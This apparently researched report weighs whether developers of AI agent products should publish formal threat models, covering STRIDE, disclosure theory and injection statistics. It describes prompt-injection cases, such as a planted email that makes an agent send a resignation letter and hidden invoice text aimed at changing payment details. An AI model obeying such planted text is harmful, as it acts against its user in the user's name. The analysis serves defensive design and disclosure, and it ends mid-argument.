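# Should developers of AI agent products publish formal threat models?

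## What a threat model is and what publishing one involves

A threat model is a structured record of what a system's designers want to protect, which attackers they expect, what they assume, what could go wrong, what they do about it and what risk remains. Software companies have written threat models since the late 1990s, mainly for their own engineers. In an AI agent product, a language model (a program that generates text by prediction) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser or an email account, with permissions that a user or company has given it. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urged technology makers in general to make their threat models public. The standard objection is that attackers would read them too. Publishing could do both more good and more harm for agents, because an agent reads text from strangers while it has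 access to the user's accounts.

### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that a user has asked to write an out-of-office reply. The agent opens the user's inbox, where an attacker has planted an email telling it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent sends the letter and never writes the reply. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, and the model found this exploit among others. OpenAI then retrained the agent against such attacks, but still thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection.

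Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, such as a web page or email, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes it to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This third party needs no password, because the agent already has the user's access and an email is enough to reach it. Criminals have started to try this, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real messages that the security company Barracuda analysed, including an invoice email with hidden text meant to make an AI summary tell staff to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not give figures on how common such emails are.

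In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem persists. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can stop it completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, meaning one that is left after defences are in place, and that designers should limit the damage an injected instruction can do.

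Security engineers describe the weak spot as a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, Shostack (2026) explains that the new edition of his textbook shortens the term to "boundary" because some learners got stuck on the meaning of trust. He also observes that engineers use the word loosely for a location, the policy that should hold there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. In the holiday case, the location and policy are easy to specify. The boundary lies between incoming mail and the model, and the policy is to treat mail as information and never as a command. But no mechanism inside the model enforces that policy, so designers have to enforce it elsewhere, for instance in ordinary code that refuses to send a message until the user has confirmed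 it, or that takes the sending tool away while the model is reading strangers' mail.

### The four questions

A threat model can start from four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says he refined their wording between 2006 and 2014. For a simple email agent, short answers might be as follows.

1. *What are we working on?* An agent that reads one person's mailbox, drafts replies and sends them from that person's account.
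2. *What can go wrong?* Anyone who knows the address can send text that the agent follows, and the agent can then leak mail or write in the user's name.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* Ask the user to confirm every outgoing message, and accept that a hurried user will sometimes confirm a bad one.
4. *Did we do a good job?* Testers mount adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to these particular defences, and record how many succeed.

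Shostack asks people not to rephrase the questions. "What are we going to do about it?" is deliberately wider than "how do we fix it?", because a team can reduce a risk, eliminate it by redesign, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The answer about the hurried user is to accept the risk, and outsiders are unlikely to learn of such a decision unless somebody writes it down. The fourth question is the loosest. Shostack's colleagues on the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a joint statement by practitioners, changed its wording to "a good enough job". He thinks the change helps beginners but draws attention away from the longer term.

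### From a diagram to a list of threats

When a team brainstorms answers to "What can go wrong?", the results depend on what people happen to remember that day. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist instead, known by its initials as STRIDE. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for over a decade. Each STRIDE category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have.

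| Threat | Property that fails | Example in an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's message passes for one from the user's manager |
| Tampering | Integrity | Planted text alters the notes the agent keeps for later tasks |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | No log shows whether the user or the agent sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent forwards tax documents to an outsider |
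| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long messages uses up the agent's quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger's text gains the user's right to send mail |

To apply the checklist, engineers first draw a data-flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe Microsoft's version in *Threat Modeling*. It uses circles for running processes, parallel lines for data stores, arrows for data flows, rectangles for people and systems outside the design, and dotted lines for trust boundaries. The threats to check for depend on the kind of element. Data flows and stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Outside people and systems are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six threats on the checklist.

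Suppose the diagram of the email agent has two outside parties (the user and the mail service), one process (the agent), one store (its notes) and six flows (request and answer, mail in and mail out, notes written and notes read). The rule gives four entries for the outside parties, six for the process, three for the store and eighteen for the flows, so the team has 31 to consider. Many will be trivial, and Hernan and colleagues advise spending most effort where data crosses a boundary, which for this agent means incoming mail.

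Drawing the system can expose omissions. In one worked example, a system that collects sales figures, the first draft showed a database that nobody read. A designer might have called the reader out of scope, meaning outside what the team undertakes to defend, but the reader mattered for security, so the revised drawing included one.

Sorting threats into categories is less exact than the table makes it look. The resignation letter belongs under elevation of privilege, but an analyst could just as well file it under spoofing, since the planted text passes for the user's instruction. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap and are not a rigorous classification. This does little harm when finding threats, because a threat that appears twice is still on the list. A bigger limitation is that the method cannot prove a system secure. Hernan and colleagues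 point out that parts that are each safe alone may become unsafe when combined, and people who use agents combine parts every time they connect another tool.

### What "formal" means

This report uses "formal" in roughly the same sense as W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the security group of the body that maintains web standards. The guide calls for a "formal threat model" for each specification, which must describe the system, with a diagram and a dictionary of its parts, and discuss the threats and the responses. This sense is weaker than the one common in computer science, where "formal" often implies mathematical proof. The guide includes formal verification only as an optional check for later.

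A formal threat model of an agent is a structured, versioned, dated document in which the developer names the attackers, assumptions, threats, defences and residual risks. It should also identify the threats the developer has decided not to address. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg told teams to do this, and to give clear reasons, for dangers that software cannot fully handle, such as an administrator who turns malicious.

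Whether a threat model should name attackers is disputed. W3C leaves them out of its sample model, arguing that describing them too closely biases the analysis. That concern is fair if naming attackers means inventing characters with motives. But a threat model for an agent can identify attackers by their access, such as anyone who can send the user an email, anyone who can edit a web page the agent visits, or anyone already logged in to the user's computer. Without this information, readers cannot tell which situations the defences are meant for.

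Threat model documents vary widely in formality. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept any format that answers the four questions, and their examples include ordinary prose, such as the "Risks and Mitigations" answers that Apple and Google published for their COVID exposure-notification system. W3C's more structured sample lists ten numbered threats to the web, most with a STRIDE label, the affected parts of the diagram and a response marked as reducing or transferring the threat. The security target used in a Common Criteria evaluation is stricter still. It states a product's threats, assumptions, objectives and security requirements for testing under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

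More structure makes it easier to compare two products, or two versions of one product, but developers still have to decide how much to include. W3C wants a short, curated set of threats because implementers will not read hundreds of rows. Kohnfelder and Shostack want to keep even fully solved threats. Their argument is stronger for a published model, because a reader who finds a threat missing cannot know whether the developer solved it or never thought of it. A summary at the front would address W3C's concern.

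### Documents often taken for a threat model

A vulnerability report concerns one flaw. Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A threat is an event that could do harm, a vulnerability is the characteristic that makes it possible, and an attack is an action that exploits the vulnerability. In the holiday case, the threat is that an outsider's text could make the agent send mail in the user's name, the vulnerability might be a sending tool that works without confirmation, and the attack is the planted email. Publishing a threat model means publishing the threats and the defences against them. It does not require listing open vulnerabilities or working attacks.

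The rules of a bug bounty, a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws, come closer to a threat model but are better treated separately. Kohnfelder and Shostack count them as one form of threat model because they show which threats are in scope. But a company may refuse to pay for a class of reports because it receives too many of them, while still defending against the threat, and bounty rules seldom explain the defences. A certification badge shows buyers that a product passed some assessment, but not which threats the assessors considered.

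The shared-responsibility chart, which cloud providers use to divide security duties between themselves and their customers, is the hardest to classify. In an exchange quoted in Shostack + Associates' *Publish your threat model!*, Matin Mavaddat argued that such a chart marks boundaries and guides threat modelling but lacks the detailed list of threats. Shostack asked in reply whether it becomes a threat model once somebody adds threats, controls, or some of the internal design. There is no sharp line between the chart and a threat model. A workable test is whether a reader can find, for a given threat, what the developer does about it and what risk remains. A chart that makes the customer responsible for "agent permissions" does not meet that test.

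### Readers and degrees of disclosure

A published threat model has several kinds of reader. Buyers use it to compare products. Integrators, who build the agent into a larger system, need to know which checks the agent already makes and which they must add. They often connect it to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Security researchers look for gaps between the design and the behaviour. Shostack has compared such outsiders with a system's creators, and one difference is their access to information. Users are exposed to the agent's risks and may have had no say in the purchase, as when an employer installs an agent in everyone's mailbox. Attackers can also read the document. A developer who withholds it for that reason relies to some degree on security through obscurity, that is, on attackers not knowing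 how the system works or how its makers defend it.

Disclosure comes in four degrees:

- **Public:** anyone can read the document without a contract or confidentiality agreement.
- **Confidential:** customers or auditors see it after signing such an agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack think this brings part of the benefit, but it usually comes too late for a buyer who is still drawing up a shortlist.
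- **Regulatory:** an authority receives it. Makers of medical devices already submit threat models to regulators in the United States.
- **None:** the document stays inside the company, or nobody has written one.

When the researcher Karol Mazurek reported a flaw in the macOS version of Cursor, an AI code editor, the developers replied that it fell outside their threat model. Shostack + Associates noted that customers could not check whether this exclusion predated the report, because the developers had not published their threat model.

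Publishing a threat model involves editing the internal version. Kohnfelder and Shostack describe removing employees' names, links to internal tickets and trade secrets, adding context that insiders already know, having someone read the draft as an attacker would, and obtaining sign-off. A developer can disclose that a secret technique defends against a given threat without revealing the technique. For an agent, the developer could disclose that a filter screens incoming mail but omit the filter's rules. The developer also needs to keep the document up to date, because a new feature, an incident or a new attack on someone else's product can make it outdated.

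The question is whether the developer of an AI agent product should give everyone a current, structured account of the product's assets, attackers, assumptions, threats, defences, exclusions and residual risks, edited as described above, when it could instead keep that account private, show it to customers in confidence or file it with a regulator. The benefits of writing a threat model do not count in favour of publishing it, because a private one brings them too. The harm to weigh against publication is attacker uplift, which is the time, money or skill an attacker saves because of the published information. It counts only to the extent that the attacker could not have learned the same things by using the product.

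## The argument for publishing and the replies to it

Kohnfelder and Shostack published their case in November 2025 as a position paper. They draw on long experience and a list of threat models that other organisations had released, but they did not test their claims or conduct a formal survey. They hope later researchers will measure the effects and costs. They wrote the paper for HealthSec 2025, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Publishing 'Publish Your Threat Model'*, and many of their examples concern medical devices. Their argument does not address AI agents. They do not claim that every product needs a public threat model, or that a product without one must be insecure.

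### Who would benefit

The case to developers is mainly commercial. Publishing lets a company that has done good security work show it, which gives it an advantage over competitors that can only ask for trust. Kohnfelder and Shostack also hope that a public document could replace some of the security questionnaires that corporate customers send to suppliers, which in their experience are expensive and please neither side. Publishing can also prevent mistaken criticism. Shostack once worked at Zero-Knowledge Systems, which published security analyses of its privacy software in 2001, and he reports that this spared the company some tedious disputes. Similarly, many critics of the COVID exposure-notification system were attacking designs they had imagined, and the published "Risks and Mitigations" described the real one. These recollections are plausible, but neither includes a comparison with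 a similar product whose makers published no such analysis.

A published threat model would save buyers the work of reconstructing what the designers already know. Source code is not a substitute, because it does not record which threats the designers expected or how staff are supposed to operate the system. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of two infusion pumps, one of which sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud while the other lets the hospital choose where to keep them. A hospital could spot that difference in a diagram while drawing up its shortlist. Omissions would also be informative, because a developer that leaves out an obvious threat may have neglected security or designed for a different kind of customer.

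Integrators would learn which checks to add and how to read a component's logs, and researchers could test whether a fix works. Kohnfelder and Shostack are less sure that end users would benefit. Patients might find the words "threat model" alarming, and a security section could lengthen a medical label that is already too long.

The benefits to buyers and integrators are the most convincing, because the developer has information that they need and can't easily get. The commercial benefit is less convincing, because it requires buyers to read the documents and then prefer the better product, and nobody has shown that they do.

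A 17-page Google white paper gives a rough idea of how this might work. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack reads it as a high-level public threat model. The paper names harmful actions and leaks of private data as the main concerns, and he thinks it helps buyers decide which extra controls they need. Though sympathetic, he did not find everything an integrator would need. He wanted the paper to be clearer about which checks Google's customers must carry out themselves, and he found the word "alignment" ambiguous, since an agent that buys a plane ticket could be serving the traveller, the travel company or the model's developer.

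### Why the authors think publishing is safe

Kohnfelder and Shostack expect readers to object that a threat model is a roadmap for attackers. They answer mainly that a threat model describes a product's defenses at the level of design. If disclosing it would help attackers, the product probably has a real vulnerability, and the developer should fix or redesign it instead of hiding it. This follows the open design principle, which holds that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. The only kind of exception they have met is when a team models a product that has already shipped and can't repair it without breaking compatibility with older systems. Even then they would publish, so that customers know to move to a newer version.

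They also argue that dedicated attackers don't need a published threat model. Iran presumably worked hard to keep its Natanz nuclear facility secret, but the Stuxnet malware got in anyway. The Threat Modeling Manifesto group (2023), which includes Shostack, made the same argument in a letter asking CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to state that attackers are "doing just fine without roadmaps". Consistent with this, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. However, skilled researchers and the makers of Stuxnet are the attackers who need the least help. A criminal who sends out invoice emails with hidden text has less time and skill, so a published threat model could help them more.

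Shostack + Associates also points to software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. Companies now disclose these lists, and no disaster has followed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a component list omits the design decisions that opponents of publishing worry about disclosing.

Kohnfelder and Shostack are more cautious than the slogan "fix it instead" suggests. They accept that any product information may help attackers a little, and that a published model with a missing threat or a weak defence can make the weakness easier to find and exploit. They recommend publishing only where the benefits exceed the effort and the risk. That balance is easy to accept for minor details, but for serious weaknesses the argument depends on the developer being able to fix them.

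Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the compromise of listing the threats but not the defences, since "information leak: trust us" gives the reader nothing to assess. They are right, although a general description of each defence would be enough for most readers.

### Mavaddat's objections

Mavaddat's *Should We Publish Threat Models?* responds to an earlier essay version of Kohnfelder and Shostack's paper, and they thank Mavaddat for comments on their drafts. Mavaddat wants developers to decide what kind of model they are publishing, for whom, and on what assumptions before they publish it, but does not oppose publication outright.

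The central objection is that a threat model detailed enough to help readers is usually too sensitive to share. Mavaddat argues that the useful content lies in details such as failure modes, exceptions and the order in which a team prioritised its defences, and that attackers can infer a company's trade-offs from these. Redacting them makes the document safe to share but usually leaves it empty.

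Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that they know of no case where redaction was not enough for a secure product. That answer is partly circular, because if redaction did fail, they could conclude that the product had not been secure. A better reply is that details more useful to buyers aren't always more dangerous. The buyer of an email agent wants to know whether it can send mail without confirmation, while an attacker wants to know which wordings get past its filter. The developer can publish the first and leave out the second. Some facts are useful to both, for example that the agent keeps reading mail when its filter is down. The dilemma therefore applies to some entries in a threat model, but it doesn't rule out publishing the rest.

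Developers who choose their own level of detail may publish empty documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies that twelve AI developers had published on severe risks from their models. Four of them received 10% for transparency about governance. Google DeepMind, for example, referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", while OpenAI and G42 named theirs. These policies are not threat models of products, but the comparison suggests that developers are often vague by choice, not because safety requires it.

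Mavaddat next points out that a threat model records what the designers intended, which the product may no longer match. This is correct, and Kohnfelder and Shostack quietly assume "reasonable care in implementation". But it is a poor reason to keep the document private, because testers can compare the product with the stated intention and find mismatches worth knowing about. The objection does support separating, within the document, what the developer designed from what it has tested.

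Mavaddat has the stronger argument about combining components. Kohnfelder and Shostack write that public threat models let integrators understand the security of the whole from models of the parts, but a secure component can be part of an insecure system. Suppose an email agent asks for confirmation before it sends any mail, and its user connects an MCP server that creates calendar invitations. A planted email could tell the agent to put private information into an invitation addressed to the attacker. Both developers' threat models might be accurate, yet neither would cover this route. Kohnfelder and Shostack's advice that integrators can "confidently" remove redundant defences looks especially risky here. Public threat models can still help, because an integrator who knows each part's assumptions has a better chance of noticing that they conflict.

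Mavaddat also worries that readers will take intentions for guarantees. The paper doesn't really answer this worry, and slightly encourages the mistake by listing an "implied commitment by the maker" among the benefits. Careful wording would help. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those whose makers understand how they reduce it. Developers could likewise write in a threat model that a defense reduces attacks, not that it stops them, and give a figure for each claimed reduction. It is unclear whether readers would notice the difference.

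The last objection is that most of the value of threat modelling comes from the discussions that help a team understand its own system. This is probably true, but the team has those discussions whether or not it publishes. The objection would count against publishing only if team members spoke less frankly because they expected outsiders to read the result.

### Costs that have nothing to do with attackers

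Kohnfelder and Shostack mention legal exposure only in an aside. They suggest that if a developer published a one-sentence statement that it had fully mitigated every threat it found, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might read this as a claim that the product had no security issues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto group takes legal exposure more seriously. It asks whether a company should be held responsible for its process or for the outcome, and whether a reasonable investment is enough if mistakes still occur. The group does not answer these questions, but it insists that companies should not end up worse off for having done threat modelling.

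Neither text cites a case in which a court or regulator penalised a company over a published threat model, so the size of this risk is unclear. The more immediate effect may be that nervous lawyers make threat models hard to read. The letter says lawyers already turn companies' risk disclosures to investors into "unreadable pablum". A dated statement of what the product does not protect against ought to be safer for the developer than a broad promise, and more useful to the reader.

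Developers might also write threat models to impress readers. Mavaddat expects publication to reward superficial completeness, and Kohnfelder and Shostack themselves list showing off good work among the benefits. *Rationalizing threat models* describes a related temptation to find another reason for excluding a threat instead of admitting that one cannot defend against it. Outside readers can only partly check for this. Anyone would notice if the threat model of an email agent left out prompt injection, but few could tell that engineers had argued against an exclusion and been overruled. A developer could keep a franker version for internal use, but would then have to maintain two documents that may become inconsistent.

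How much work upkeep takes depends on how fast the product and its surroundings change. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest periodic reviews, perhaps once a year, and extra ones when users turn out to be less skilled than the designers hoped or when the environment changes. Their example of such a change is Microsoft's Recall feature, which began recording messages that had otherwise existed only in encrypted form. They describe publishing as cheap for a company that already has a good threat model, which many agent developers may not have. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes teams that already have agents in production but do not yet have threat models in place. Even a team with an older model might need to extend it to cover threats from language models that STRIDE may miss, for which Shostack + Associates now offers a separate checklist,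 PHANTOM-B. Most of this work would be worth doing anyway, so publishing adds only the editing, the legal review and the public updates.

Copying by competitors seems the least serious of these drawbacks. Kohnfelder and Shostack think that a company which copies another's threat model mainly harms itself, because it skips the analysis and publishes a document that doesn't match its product. If competitors also copy the defences, their users become safer, but the company that did the work loses some of its advantage. Kohnfelder and Shostack also admit in a footnote that publishing may start a pointless argument.

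A nervous developer can publish in stages. Senki's *Yes, Publish Your Threat Model!* recommends opening threat models to everyone in the company, then to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and finally to the public, with rewards for customers who find holes. It cites the Citicorp Center in New York, where a student's questions led the engineer William LeMessurier to discover serious flaws in the tower's design. The case is a good example of what outside questions can achieve, but it is little help in judging the risk of publishing, because the danger to the tower was wind, which does not adapt to published plans as an attacker can.

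### What changes for agents

In ordinary software, a statement such as "the server rejects unsigned requests" is always true unless there is a bug, but "the agent ignores instructions in incoming mail" describes a tendency that can vary from one run to the next. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, refers to "non-deterministic systems with fuzzy boundaries". An agent's threat model therefore has to separate rules that ordinary code enforces from behaviour that the model only tends to show. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly says that people who build AI hacking tools should publish which actions the software around the model is designed to refuse, and which it cannot reliably refuse because the model is unpredictable.

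Defences that work only part of the time also need numbers, and a single number can mislead. VentureBeat reported results from an Anthropic system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards the second figure was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, then about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%:

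$$1-(1-0.178)^8 \approx 0.79$$

The attackers needed 200, which suggests that some of the test scenarios were easy to break and others were hard. Buyers can learn a lot from published overall rates and attackers very little, but publishing a list of the scenarios that broke first would show attackers where to start.

All such figures go out of date quickly because models are updated often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with version 5.1 in between. An annual review would have missed two of the three. A newer model is also not necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, had the best result yet on one prompt-injection benchmark but scored between two earlier models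 on safety tests for coding and computer use. More training does not guarantee a safer model either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

Safety results also depend on the software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that the bare model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. On the claude.ai website, where the model also receives Anthropic's standing instructions, both versions scored 99.5%. Those requests came from users and not from planted text, but a threat model for an agent also has to specify the model version and configuration, or readers won't know which product the figures describe.

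### Can the developer fix the flaw instead?

Shostack's own earlier work, *Inherent Threats* (2024), offers a way to test the "fix it instead" answer by placing threats on a spectrum. At one end are accidents, such as cloud storage that anyone can read, which a developer can fix completely. In the middle are tradeoffs, such as a spam filter that either blocks some real mail or lets some spam through. At the other end are threats inherent to what the product does. A banking app that sends money can send it to the wrong place, and no protection against this will be perfect, so the bank relies more on detecting errors and responding to them. "Fix it instead" suits accidents. The later paper's exception for compatibility covers one kind of tradeoff, but the paper makes no similar exception for inherent threats.

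Prompt injection looks inherent to agents that read strangers' text. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent encounters could carry an attack, and the agent has to read such pages to do its job. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports the same view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation.

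The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* provides the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when it had two extra defences, one that scanned incoming content and one that blocked dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers adapt. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, so prompt injection remains a problem for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

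Kohnfelder and Shostack could reply that the developer should redesign the system around the model, which is often good advice. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's content should have only that person's privileges. An agent that followed this rule could not have sent the resignation letter. There is also some evidence that redesign works. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* quotes researchers who rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They disclosed their findings to Google and, after Google deployed mitigations, judged that the risk could fall to between very low and medium.

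However, redesign can make an agent less useful. Google's white paper warns that conventional restrictions can go too far in this respect, and an email assistant that can never reply to a stranger would be of little use. David C accepts that some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and suggests that these may not be good uses for a language model. Other developers will knowingly accept the risk. Since they have already decided to live with an inherent threat, telling them to fix it first does not help them decide whether to publish.

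What developers should publish depends on what attackers could learn without it. Attackers already know that prompt injection works. Knowing which actions the agent takes without confirmation would help them more, but anyone with an account can find that out in an afternoon. Keeping the details of detection secret has some value. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. Attackers who knew exactly what triggered an alert could avoid it, whereas now they have to risk discovery to find out. Withholding these details also doesn't conceal a flaw that the developer needs to fix.

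Kohnfelder and Shostack's advice on redaction addresses this better than their advice to fix things. A developer could disclose that it suspends the agent after failed tool calls but leave out the thresholds. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the similar example of banknotes, which people know contain secret features against forgery.

The argument for warning customers also needs adjusting for agents. Customers who learn of a weakness in an old product can upgrade, but no version of an agent is free of prompt injection. They can still limit the damage by withholding permissions, disconnecting tools or keeping the agent away from certain mailboxes, but they need specifics to do this. To decide whether to let the agent read its payroll inbox, a company would need to know, for example, that text in an incoming email can cause the agent to forward attachments without asking, not just that "prompt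 injection remains a risk."

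## Theories of when secrecy about a design protects it

The idea that a design should be safe to reveal is older than computers. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote Auguste Kerckhoffs's advice from 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". An army can replace a lost key the same day, but replacing the whole system takes new equipment and training. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied this idea to computers as the open design principle, which says that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easy to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it suits their purpose. Saltzer and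 Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to expect the design of any widely distributed system to stay secret.

Both principles forbid a design that fails once attackers learn how it works. They allow secret keys and secrecy as an extra layer, and neither requires anyone to publish everything. A developer whose only defence is an email filter with private rules doesn't comply. The developer would comply if the agent also asked the user before sending mail, because that check still works if the rules leak.

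Keys and designs are harder to tell apart in agents. The score at which a filter blocks an email is part of the design, but the developer can change it in minutes, like a key. A tendency the model learned in training may take weeks to change. How fast the developer can replace a leaked secret is therefore a better guide to whether to rely on secrecy than whether engineers call it a key or part of the design.

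### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor, noticed that computer experts believed there was "no security through obscurity" while soldiers believed that "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he proposed judging a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, illustrated here with facts about an email agent.

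| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: prompt injection exists | Open source: the agent replies to strangers without asking the user |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the exact score at which the filter blocks an email | Information sharing: a working attack that also succeeds against other companies' agents |

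A threat model can contain facts from several of these cells.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to examine what makes a hidden defence work, and so how much disclosure helps attackers. The first factor is how well the pit works against someone who doesn't know about it, and a first trespasser may well fall in. The number of attacks also matters, because someone who has fallen into the pit won't fall for it again. So does the amount an attacker learns from each attempt. Falling into a pit reveals it, whereas a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Attackers may also tell each other where the pit is. Finally, the defender may be able to fill in old pits and dig new ones, which makes what attackers learned earlier useless.

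Swire's model ranks each factor only as high or low, without assigning numbers. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Shostack praised the model but called it "semi-mathematical" for this reason. In his reply, Swire agreed that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

Most of the factors that determine whether secrecy protects a design count against it for agents. An attacker can open an account, connect a mailbox and use a script to send a thousand emails to it. The attacker can usually tell from the agent's behaviour whether an attack worked, though not always which defence stopped it. An attack is a piece of text, so attackers can share it in a single forum post. The same model serves many customers, so wording that works on the attacker's own mailbox has a good chance of working on other people's.

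Aitel (2004), a security specialist, objected to Swire on a mailing list that attackers can run a program as often as they need to. Swire replied that this isn't true when the software runs on someone else's system. Many agents do run on the developer's servers, but customers can use them all day, so Aitel's objection mostly holds. The developer can at least log the attempts, although an attacker testing a private mailbox looks much like a customer trying out the product.

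Speed of change is the factor that favours secrecy. The developer of a hosted agent can change a filter for every customer overnight, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. This strengthens the case for hiding alert rules. It adds little to the case for hiding the list of actions that need confirmation, because changing that list every week would confuse users.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many of them are outside the organisation, the organisation cannot inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to improve their defences. A general can brief soldiers in private and give them orders, but an agent developer with thousands of customers can do neither, which is a good reason to publish whatever those customers need to act on.

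Swire also expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a sequel in which he separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A developer may want to keep a threat model private for competitive reasons, so its wish to do so is weak evidence that secrecy protects its users.

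### What probing costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much secrecy might be worth. Suppose an email agent skips confirmation when it replies within an existing conversation, and its developer doesn't disclose this. If each probe has a 5% chance of revealing the rule, an attacker needs 20 probes on average. The chance of having learned it after 60 is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60}\approx 0.95$$

At three minutes a probe, the average attacker needs an hour to find the answer. Publication saves a hundred attackers 100 hours in total if they work separately, but only about one hour if the first to succeed posts the answer.

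If 5,000 companies are considering the agent and each would spend two hours working out the same fact, publication saves them 10,000 hours, or $500,000 at $50 an hour. Saving a criminal an hour can do more harm than saving a buyer an hour does good, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But even if the attackers work separately, publication would do more harm than good only if it caused more than $5,000 of extra losses for each hour it saved them. Most attackers willing to spend that hour would have attacked anyway, slightly later.

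The comparison can reverse in several ways:

- **The fact is hard to find.** If each probe succeeds only once in 10,000 times, the average attacker needs 500 hours, and a hundred of them working separately need 50,000.
- **Probing is risky.** Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of revealing the rule and a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. The attacker then succeeds only one time in three, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3. This protection disappears if opening a new account is cheap.
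- **The rule changes quickly.** If the developer replaces it after every ten probes, an attacker has about a 40% chance of learning each version before it expires.
- **Few buyers need the fact.** Hardly anyone will choose an email agent by the exact score at which its filter blocks a message.

Alert thresholds could meet all four conditions, but the confirmation rule probably meets none. The calculation overstates the benefit of secrecy because it treats probes as independent, while real attackers learn from their failures. Experiments with attackers who know an agent's defences give a better estimate of the saving than invented numbers.

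### Anderson's equivalence result

Swire's model treats help to attackers and help to defenders as separate quantities. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed in 2002 that under ideal conditions they cancel out. His *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from models of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove bugs. After *t* hours of testing, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

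Suppose the developer hides the design, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. This slows attackers by a factor of λ. But if testers have worked under the same handicap, their *t* hours have achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours would have done with an open design, and more bugs remain. The two effects cancel:

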